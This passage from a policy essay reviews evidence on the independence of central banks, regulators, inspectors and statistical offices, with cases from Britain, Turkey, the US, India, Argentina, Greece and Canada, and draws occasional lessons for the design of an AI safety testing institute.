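Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015) examined the party ties of more than 700 people appointed by sixteen West European governments to top posts at regulatory agencies between 1996 and 2013. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely its appointees were to have links to a governing party.

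These findings are more consistent than they seem. If a minister can no longer dismiss an agency's head or give orders, choosing the head is the last chance to influence the agency, so the minister chooses more carefully. The head will then serve the full term, and the low turnover will make the agency look independent. Long fixed terms therefore protect an agency much better when the minister does not choose the head alone.

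### London, May 1997

Studying a sudden change in the law avoids some of these difficulties, because a country's history, banks and public opinion don't change overnight. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates, which the chancellor had set until then. Cukierman and colleagues had given the Bank's charter a score of only 0.27 for independence. Few people in the markets expected the move so soon.

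The British government sells ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices. The gap between their yields shows roughly how much inflation investors expect. If ordinary bonds yield 7 per cent and indexed ones 3 per cent, investors expect inflation of about 4 per cent. Mark Spiegel (1998), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that this gap narrowed by around half a percentage point after the announcement.

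The improvement also lasted. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) studied how British investors reacted to ordinary economic news. Before the reform, surprising figures for growth or prices changed the inflation investors expected many years ahead. After it, such news hardly moved those expectations.

This is among the best evidence that a legal change can have an effect by itself, but the evidence has limits. Brown raised interest rates by a quarter of a point the same day. Investors were also still learning what kind of government Labour would be, and the announcement may have moved markets partly because a chancellor willing to give up this power probably disliked inflation.

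Ministers also kept some powers under the Bank of England Act 1998. They set the inflation target, and in extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank instructions through an order. Parliament has to approve the order, so a government that wants to overrule the Bank has to do so in public. This power resembles the override that Lohmann proposed.

### Three governors in Ankara

In Turkey, by contrast, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Presidential decrees in 2018 had already given him sole power to appoint the governor.

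The clearest case is that of Naci Ağbal, who became governor of Turkey's central bank in November 2020 and raised the main interest rate from 10.25 to 19 per cent in four months. Two days after the final increase, Erdoğan replaced him with Şahap Kavcıoğlu, who had criticised high interest rates in a newspaper column. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets opened on Monday and ended the day about 8 per cent down. By the end of 2021, Kavcıoğlu had cut the rate to 14 per cent. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, worsened by a jump in world energy prices.

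The previous dismissal had the opposite effect. When Erdoğan replaced Murat Uysal with Ağbal in November 2020, the lira rose because traders expected the new governor to be tougher. Traders therefore respond to the policy they expect next and don't punish a government for the firing itself. A testing institute has even less protection, since no market prices its findings.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

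The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and in the Fed's first 111 years no president tried to fire one. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038, of mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Within half an hour President Trump demanded her resignation, and five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal. She sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case went on.

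American markets hardly reacted. Share prices rose the next day, and yields on long-term government bonds went up only slightly. Investors may have expected the courts to stop him, or thought that one vote in a committee of twelve mattered little, so the muted response does not show that they thought the Federal Reserve's independence was unimportant.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which the justices decided by five votes to four on 29 June 2026, the government put forward three arguments, and the majority rejected them all:

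- Only the president can judge what counts as cause. The majority replied that courts can review his reasons, since otherwise "for cause" would mean nothing.
- Any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is enough. The majority required more than that. It told courts to consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, and to ask whether the president simply wants a more congenial replacement. It did not accept Cook's view that only a few specific kinds of failure could ever count.
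- A court can't keep an official in office during the lawsuit. The majority held that it can.

The decision rested on a narrower ground. Trump had not given Cook the account of the evidence, the way to answer it and the deadline for answering that the statute requires before a dismissal. The majority also held that the governors' protection is constitutional. It favored a strict standard for a practical reason as well, because governors would feel pressure when they voted if they knew that any old misstep could be a pretext for removing them.

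The dispute continued after the ruling, which set out how the president could try again. On 9 October 2026 he set up a committee to investigate Cook and called a White House hearing for 5 November, which his memo said she "shall" attend, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The hearing has since moved to 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said she would consider attending if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence. He objected in particular to Kevin Hassett, a longtime economic adviser to Trump, who he said had prejudged the case. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) adds that her lawyers consider the outcome predetermined.

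Cook was still a governor in early December 2026, more than fifteen months after her dismissal letter. The law gave her that time and forced the president to argue his case in court. But one unfinished case can't show how often such protection works. It also can't show whether other governors now vote more cautiously, since nobody can observe how they would have voted otherwise.

### What protection American officials have left

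On the same day, the court voted six to three to remove the protection against dismissal at another agency, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Trump had fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The agency's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump cited none of these grounds and said that their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

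In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who has to work through others and can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the court had made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission, on the theory that it exercised no executive power. The majority overruled what was left of that decision, pointing out that the commission now enforces about 80 statutes, issues binding rules and takes companies to court.

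The three dissenting justices answered that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why only a body that influences interest rates should be exempt from the rule. The majority replied that the Federal Reserve follows the first national banks of 1791 and 1816, which the founding generation deliberately kept out of the president's control, partly because Alexander Hamilton feared that even a suspicion of political management would ruin the bank's credit. In practice, the court has kept protection from removal where, according to commitment theory, a broken promise does a government the most harm.

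The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains what the ruling decided and what it left open.

| Officials | Protection from removal |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve governors | Removal only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond, with review by the courts |
| Federal Trade Commission | None |
| Other commissions that make rules, judge cases or sue companies | Probably none, though their statutes still promise it |
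| Judges of special courts such as the Tax Court | Undecided |
| "Inferior officers", who work under the head of a department | Undecided |
| Civil servants | Statutes still apply, but their constitutional footing is less certain |

The last row affects the most people. In the ABA Journal, the law professor Gillian Metzger noted that the ruling includes no explicit exception for civil service protections. If courts extend its logic to those protections, a president could fire the scientists who write an agency's reports, as well as the agency's head.

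According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require the Senate's consent for more appointments, set a minimum number of members for any decision, or demand a supermajority, which on a balanced commission requires at least one vote from the other party. These rules slow a president down but don't stop him from firing people, and they can leave an agency unable to act.

The ruling may also leave room for a body that only tests products and publishes the results. The majority tied executive power to acts that bind or punish private parties, such as rules, judgments and lawsuits, and accepted that not every office Congress creates has such power. A testing body with its own statute and no enforcement powers might therefore be able to keep a head who is protected from dismissal, although no court has ruled on the question. CAISI is a poor candidate as it stands, because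 it sits inside the Commerce Department and its directors have not stayed long.

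## Experiments and staff records: how inspected firms gain influence

Protection from dismissal can shield an official from a president, but it does little to limit the influence of the companies the official inspects, which may pay for the inspection or offer the inspector a job. Researchers can study this kind of influence more directly than they can study central banks. An Indian state let researchers assign pollution auditors at random, for example, but no government would choose its central bank governor that way.

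### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The pollution board of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to file a yearly audit. The somewhat smaller plants in this group each chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The auditors visited three times a year, measured what came out of the drains and boiler stacks, and reported to the plant and the board.

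There were safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing false figures. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some samples.

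The auditors also had little reason to be honest. An auditor with ten clients who reports truthfully on one may lose that client, and the other nine may hear about it and look for a more lenient auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They left about half under the old rules and randomly chose the rest for a new system with four changes:

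- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

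Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, when the auditors were not expecting it. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell in a narrow band just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings wrongly showed a plant complying.

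The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Better pay attracting better auditors can't explain the drop, because many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. For organic waste, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

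This makes sense given how the board punished plants. It kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports might have much less effect if they went to a body that can't penalise anyone, although publishing them could make up for some of that.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all began together and the sample was too small to test each separately. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still pick their auditor, central payment would not stop them from choosing a lenient one, and without repeat checks a plant could still pay an assigned auditor on the side.

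Accuracy pay started a year later, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation as soon as accuracy pay began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. That is suggestive, but every plant under the new system got the change at once, so something else that happened to them early in 2010 could also explain the jump.

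### One bank, two supervisors

State-chartered American banks have a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since a 1994 law, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), which covers capital, loan quality, management, earnings, cash and exposure to market swings.

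A set schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank, so a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient one. If one supervisor regularly gives the same bank worse marks than the other, the difference comes from the supervisors.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation between federal and state bank supervisors to compare them. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when a federal supervisor was in charge.

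The milder rating may be the correct one. State regulators also complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, one of the parties to the comparison. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on the researchers' view of who was right. States whose supervisors were lenient relative to the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the government money they took in the financial crisis. A bank was also more likely to fail later if the gap between its two ratings was wider.

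Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the two supervisors complement each other by having a friendly state examiner learn things the bank would hide from a strict federal one. One reason is that state supervisors were reversing federal downgrades, which would make little sense if the two were working as a team. Another is that state supervisors were most lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was weak and banks most needed a thorough examination.

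The local economy was the main explanation for the gap, and local unemployment predicted state leniency better than anything else the researchers tried. Some state agencies were also short of money and skilled staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The rotation schedule isolates the difference between supervisors, but to explain that difference the researchers had to compare states that differ in many ways. Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the gap to industry capture in the abstract of a 2012 draft, but a year later they no longer did.

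An examiner with no corrupt motive can therefore still go easy on a firm because the examiner's employers want it to keep lending and hiring. The pressure then comes from the sponsor, even though the industry benefits. A government that hopes its own AI companies will outgrow foreign ones has a similar reason to want leniency.

Rotating supervisors doesn't seem to fix this either. Before the 1994 law, both supervisors examined a bank in every period. When they began to alternate, supervision became more lenient, because the stricter one now examined the bank only half the time.

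### The next job

Staff often move from an agency to the firms it deals with. According to the business school Chicago Booth, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices over five years in which former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, disclosed that they would represent companies before the agency. Some had left the SEC only days earlier. Such counts indicate how common these moves are, but not whether anyone did a favour in return for a job.

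*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides better evidence, from the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether inventions deserve patents, usually from applications prepared by law firms, and some later join those firms. In data on more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, about 1,000 examiners left for law firms. They had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

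An innocent explanation is that an examiner admires a firm with good applications, approves many of them, and later wants to work there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms near the examiner's new employer that had never employed the examiner. Someone who hopes to move to Denver, for example, has a reason to please several Denver firms, including those that never make an offer. The examiners showed much of the same leniency to the nearby firms.

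The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, a common sign of lower quality. Examiners' admiration for one good law firm would not easily explain all this.

The prospect of a private-sector job can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and two colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Cases handled by lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC recovered more of the investors' losses, led to criminal proceedings more often, and were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant.

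The likely reason is that defence firms want to hire lawyers who know how to win these cases, so a lawyer who goes easy on defendants would look like a poor recruit. In the patent office, by contrast, outsiders pay little attention to any one routine approval, and a law firm gains more from a friendly examiner than a brilliant one.

So the direction of the effect seems to depend on what the next employer can see and what it values. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reaches a similar view after reviewing the literature, where findings differ between agencies. This is a reason for a body that tests products to publish findings under the names of the people who made them, since finding a serious fault in public shows future employers a tester's skill.

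Many governments make officials wait a year or two before they can work or lobby for a firm they oversaw. Neither study tested such a rule. It might stop the favours in the patent office, but it might also deter the ambitious lawyers the SEC wants to recruit.

### Fees and deadlines at the drug regulator

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee for each application to sell a new drug. In return, the agency promised to decide faster. It now aims to decide nine in ten applications within 6 months for an urgent drug and 10 months for an ordinary one (originally 12). If it missed these targets, it risked losing the fees that pay many of its reviewers.

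Unlike under the old system in Gujarat, a drug company pays the same fee whatever the verdict, and it can't take its application to a more lenient American agency. The industry gains influence through the terms of the fee law, which expires every five years. The FDA negotiates each new version with the companies before it goes to Congress.

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of American bureaus, studied the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. They reported that 14 per cent of the drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

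The FDA replied that the data contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said that many were missing from the agency's own records too. The corrected figures were 15 per cent of 88 drugs and 5 per cent of 226. That is only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed cases could change the result.

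*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data and showed that the deadlines changed when the agency acted. Among urgent drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. There was no such spike before 1992.

They then compared 337 drugs. The odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high for a drug approved in the last two months before its deadline, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, though the second estimate is very imprecise because few drugs were withdrawn. These differences probably don't arise just because doubtful drugs take longer to review, since the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which took longer still.

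Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from haste in the final weeks, when staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. They accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients got useful drugs sooner.

Other economists have disputed how robust the deadline effect is, and a separate finding raises doubts about whether industry is to blame for the haste. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 per cent of them, more than twice the average for other months, and approvals also rose at the end of each month. In the Asian countries they jumped just before the Lunar New Year.

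Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. No fee agreement sets a December target, so officials seem to hurry to finish pending work. Some of the FDA's haste may have the same cause, and an agency with no industry funding might rush too.

The evidence on the fees themselves is thinner. The 1992 law introduced fees and deadlines together, so there is no period with only one of them to compare. By fiscal year 2024, fees covered almost half of the FDA's budget and 69 per cent of its budget for conventional, small-molecule drugs, according to RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming, not gutting, PDUFA*.

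Critics point to individual approvals, and *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, describes two. The agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after an expert committee had advised against it. An official approved Elevidys, a muscular dystrophy treatment, although the agency's own reviewers saw no satisfactory proof that it worked for all the patients concerned. Officials overruled scientists in both cases, but patients' groups also campaign hard for such drugs, and the fees may have played no part.

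Fees also failed to protect the agency from its sponsor. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that the Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in July 2025, and that the agency has to stop collecting fees when the government shuts down. The companies monitor how the agency spends their money. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in February 2026 their negotiators asked why payroll spending from the fees had risen in a year of staff cuts. The current fee law expires in September 2027.

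### When the firm inspects itself

Experiments and staff records cover examiners who work outside the firm. American aviation law also lets the regulator hand much of the checking to the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise an aircraft maker's employees, who stay on the company's payroll, to confirm on the agency's behalf that a design meets the safety rules. The FAA has delegated checks in some form for decades because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part itself.

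The best-known failure of this arrangement is the agency's certification of Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this, and they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

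The House of Representatives' transportation committee published the final report of its investigation in 2020. The report cited Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who did the checking for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

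The FAA had the legal right to the information but didn't get it, because it relied on the company to point out what mattered. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the agency to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and forbids their managers to interfere. Delegation doesn't always end badly, however. American flying became much safer over the decades when the agency was delegating more of its work.

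### One agency, two purposes

An agency can also lean towards an industry because the law requires it to promote that industry. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether those stations were safe.

In the mid-1960s the commission had scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory update an earlier estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident. Their worst case was about 45,000 deaths. The commission did not release the work until 1973, after outsiders demanded it under the freedom of information law. By then scientists from the commission's own laboratories were openly questioning whether the emergency cooling systems in the reactors it had licensed would work.

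Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and moved research and development to a separate agency. Many of the old safety staff joined the new commission and kept their working habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the new commission still showed signs of the old promotional attitude and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

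The FAA's history also suggests that a single purpose is not enough. Congress removed the agency's duty to promote air travel in 1996, more than twenty years before the agency certified the 737 MAX. But these cases can't show that separating promotion from regulation achieved nothing, because nobody can observe how an undivided Atomic Energy Commission would have behaved after 1974. The old commission's silence about the Brookhaven estimate is still a good reason to worry about any testing body that must also promote what it tests, as the American AI centre must in its dealings abroad.

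### Which features have causal support

| Feature | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The firm neither chooses nor pays its examiner | Randomised experiment in Gujarat | Strong for the package of assignment, central payment and repeat checks; unknown for each part alone |
| Pay that rewards accuracy | Jump in reported pollution in Gujarat's second year | Suggestive |
| Rotation between examiners | Fixed schedule for American state banks | Strong evidence that examiners differ; alternating diluted the stricter one |
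| Limits on later jobs | Patent examiners and SEC lawyers | Good evidence that future jobs matter, in either direction; no test of a waiting period |
| Industry fees | FDA | No separate evidence, because fees and deadlines arrived together |
| Decision deadlines | FDA approvals | A repeated but disputed link with safety problems |
| Checks by the agency's own staff | 737 MAX | One case |
| A single purpose | Atomic Energy Commission, FAA | Cases only, with mixed results |

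The repeat checks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy. They need a second team that can test the same thing, and the first team must not know which of its results the second will check. For an AI safety institute, the second team could come from an institute in another country, if the developer gives both teams access.

That condition is serious because in all these settings the law required firms to undergo some kind of examination. A bank can't turn its supervisor away, and a drug company can't sell a new drug without approval. Gujarat's board could close a plant that filed no audit, but about three in ten of the plants still filed none in each year of the experiment.

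## Case histories: statistical offices that published unwelcome numbers

Gujarat's auditors were lenient with plants because the plants paid them. A statistical office is in a similar position, because its government funds it and can lose votes over an unwelcome figure. The evidence on that relationship comes mostly from individual disputes between offices and governments.

### Four protections

Statisticians have tried to set rules for such disputes. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), which began as a European text in 1992, require agencies to choose their methods on professional grounds alone and to release figures impartially, but there is no penalty for breaking them. The European Statistics Code of Practice (2005) is more detailed. In Britain, the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* gave the national code a statutory basis. Four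 protections recur in these texts, each against a different kind of interference.

Statistical offices announce the date and time of a release months ahead, so ministers can't delay bad unemployment figures until after an election or bring good ones forward without people noticing. The calendar doesn't protect the content of the release.

Limits on early access give ministers less time to distract from a bad number or interfere with it. A minister who sees the number a week early can schedule a rival announcement for the same morning, leak the least embarrassing part or press the office to recheck it. Under the British act, an independent board writes the code of practice, but the code cannot cover early access, which ministers regulate. In 2008 they allowed 24 hours for most statistics in England. John Pullinger, the National Statistician, ended early access to his own office's figures in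 July 2017. The economist Alexander Kurov and two colleagues later found that market prices had often begun to move in the direction the British figures implied before they were published, and that this drift faded after the change.

Publishing methods guards against less obvious tampering. Suppose food prices rise by 30 per cent in a year, while regulated fares and bills rise by 4 per cent. If households spend half their money on each, inflation is 17 per cent. An office that cuts the weight of food from a half to a fifth gets 9.2 per cent without falsifying any prices. If it has to publish its weights, any outsider can redo the calculation with the old ones and get 17 per cent.

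The last protection is to give the chief statistician the final say. The European code gives the heads of statistical offices "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases. A minister who wants a different method has to persuade the chief statistician or replace them. Britain's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* also makes replacement harder, because the Crown appoints the National Statistician and the board employs them.

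### Argentina: a price index nobody believed

Argentina's statistical office, INDEC, had almost no legal independence. A 1968 law let the government choose its director, and the office was part of the economy ministry. The law was strict mainly about confidentiality, which meant staff could not reveal which shops supplied their prices.

After defaulting in 2001, Argentina's government had swapped much of its debt for bonds that rose in value with official inflation, so every extra point of inflation cost it money. It also faced a presidential election in October 2007. Guillermo Moreno, the domestic trade secretary, demanded the names of the shops whose prices went into the index. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, refused, and the government removed her at the end of January 2007.

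Moreno's allies took over the index almost at once and changed its methods. For years, official inflation stayed at around 8 to 10 per cent while most private estimates were above 20. Staff who protested lost their posts or moved to other work.

But Argentina's provinces had their own statistical offices, and several kept publishing price indices that showed much higher inflation. Shop prices also remained public, and the economist Alberto Cavallo collected them every day from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, from October 2007 to March 2011. His online index came close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina it rose by about 20 per cent a year, against an official 8 per cent. The close match in the other four countries makes the Argentine gap convincing, because it shows that supermarket websites don't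 generally exaggerate inflation.

In 2011 the government fined private consultancies that published their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then announced the average of those estimates every month.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members promise to supply accurate data, did not censure Argentina until February 2013, six years after Bevacqua's removal. Argentina was the first country to receive that sanction. The government introduced a new index a year later, but private estimates of inflation soon exceeded its figures too. The opposition won the presidency in 2015, and its government suspended the index for several months and rebuilt it properly. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016. In 2024 a court gave Moreno a suspended three-year prison sentence over the affair.

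Commitment theory predicted that price statistics would be among the safest from manipulation, because a government that doctors them is soon penalised. In Argentina the penalty was weak, because the country could borrow little abroad after its default, and understating inflation immediately reduced what the government owed on its existing inflation-linked bonds. The legal position of INDEC, the national statistics office, has changed little. Its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 after the government postponed an updated price index.

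### Greece: fifteen years in court

Greece had strong rules on statistical independence by the time its dispute began. In January 2010 Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported that Greek deficit figures were unreliable and that politics had influenced them. Parliament replaced the finance ministry's statistical office with an independent authority, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a statistics expert from the IMF, became its president in August 2010.

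Early in 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of under 4 per cent of national income for that year. By April 2010 the estimate had reached 13.6 per cent. On 10 November 2010 Georgiou sent Eurostat a figure of 15.4 per cent. Greece already relied on emergency loans, and a bigger deficit meant deeper cuts. A member of ELSTAT's own board accused Georgiou of inflating the number, and prosecutors opened an investigation in September 2011.

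Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, argues that both parties that governed in those years found the accusation useful because it let them blame the lenders and a technocrat for austerity. She is a former IMF official and openly supports Georgiou, but the sequence of cases is hard to explain unless some politicians wanted a conviction.

Prosecutors pursued Georgiou on three fronts:

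- **Inflating the deficit.** Judges cleared him, and the Greek supreme court annulled the decision. In May 2018 it did so again, which the American Statistical Association (2018) called an injustice. Judges cleared him a third time in 2019.
- **Slander.** He had defended his figures against those of his predecessors. A court convicted him of "simple slander", which in Greece can cover true statements that damage someone's reputation. According to Amstat News (2023), the supreme court annulled an appeal ruling that had upheld this verdict in May 2023.
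- **Breach of duty.** He had sent the 2009 figures to Eurostat without first asking ELSTAT's seven-member board.

The breach of duty charge against Georgiou concerned the fourth protection. A court acquitted him in December 2016, but an appeal court convicted him in August 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The appeal court reasoned that Greek law gave the job of publishing to ELSTAT as a body, and that he had turned himself into a "quasi-one-person executive organ". The European code gives the head of a statistical office roughly that role for releases. The heads of the Austrian, Finnish, French, Irish and Italian institutes supported his reading, according to Amstat News' *New Year Hopes for Andreas Georgiou as Court Decisions Loom*.

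In *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial, because Greece's supreme court had ignored his request to ask the European Union's own court what the code meant and had given no reason. The judges did not interpret the code themselves, but their ruling was enough to reopen the case. The supreme court annulled the conviction in September 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported.

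Eurostat accepted Greek deficit data without reservations from November 2010 onwards, governments of both parties continued to use the figures, and Georgiou completed his five-year term. The law protected the figures much better than it protected him. His successors, and the heads of other statistical offices facing angry politicians, are probably aware of this.

Outsiders had been much worse at catching the false figures before 2010. Eurostat established in 2004 that Greece had understated its deficits for years, including those on which it joined the euro, but it could only question the data Greece sent. Member states refused in 2005 to let Eurostat audit national accounts and agreed only in 2010, after the damage was done. Bernhard Rauch and three colleagues showed in 2011 that a simple test might have helped. In many kinds of real data, about 30 per cent of numbers begin with the digit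 1 and under 5 per cent begin with 9, and invented numbers often don't follow this pattern. Among the euro countries, Greece's reported data deviated from it the most. The test can only raise suspicion, and Rauch and his colleagues ran it after the figures were already known to be false.

### Canada: a legal order to use a worse method

Canada's Statistics Act at the time put the chief statistician under a minister's direction and had the cabinet set the census questions, which left politicians in control of methods. They used that control in 2010, though nobody falsified anything.

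In Canada's 2006 census, four in five households filled in a short form, and the rest had to complete a long one about subjects such as income, work and housing. In June 2010 Stephen Harper's Conservative government made the long form voluntary, arguing that the state shouldn't threaten people with fines or jail for keeping such details private. It sent the new survey to about one household in three to make up for a lower response rate.

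A larger sample doesn't correct the bias in a voluntary survey. Suppose 20 per cent of households are poor, and 50 per cent of poor households answer while 75 per cent of the others do. The poor then make up 10 of every 70 replies, or about 14 per cent. Sending out twice as many forms would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate just as far from the truth. Voluntary testing of AI models has the same weakness, because the developers who take part may differ from those who don't.

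The industry minister, Tony Clement, suggested in public that Statistics Canada was comfortable with the change. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, could not reveal his confidential advice. He resigned on 21 July 2010, saying in a statement that a voluntary survey "can not" replace a mandatory census.

By resigning, he let the public know what the experts thought, but the government went ahead despite protests from several hundred organisations. The response rate fell from about 94 per cent to 69 per cent. Although Statistics Canada could no longer choose its method, it remained open about the quality of its data. It published those rates and withheld results for about a quarter of Canada's municipalities because too few people had replied.

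The government published its decision, so outsiders knew about it from the start. They had more trouble measuring the harm, because they would normally have checked a voluntary survey against the mandatory one. They could use tax records to check the income data, but they had nothing comparable for subjects such as the languages people use at work.

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government restored the mandatory form in November 2015, the day after taking office. Sheikh's successor, Wayne Smith, resigned in September 2016 because Statistics Canada had to rely on a central government agency for its computers, which he believed gave that agency an effective veto over the office's work.

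A law of December 2017 gave the chief statistician authority over methods and a fixed term of up to five years, with removal only for cause. The cabinet can still overrule the chief statistician on methods, but only through a formal order that the minister must put before Parliament. The Treasury has a similar power over the Bank of England. The cabinet also still sets the census questions, so a repeat of 2010 remains possible, though the law would make it more embarrassing.

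### The United States: the commissioner goes, the numbers continue

The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) serves a four-year term but, unlike a Federal Reserve governor, can be fired by the president at any time. A White House directive sets stricter rules for data releases. The bureau must publish its calendar for the year in advance, the president's economic advisers receive the main figures shortly before release, and officials may not comment until after it. Presidents can break the rule on commenting without penalty. In June 2018, over an hour before a strong jobs report, President Trump wrote that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers, and traders took this as a sign that they would be good.

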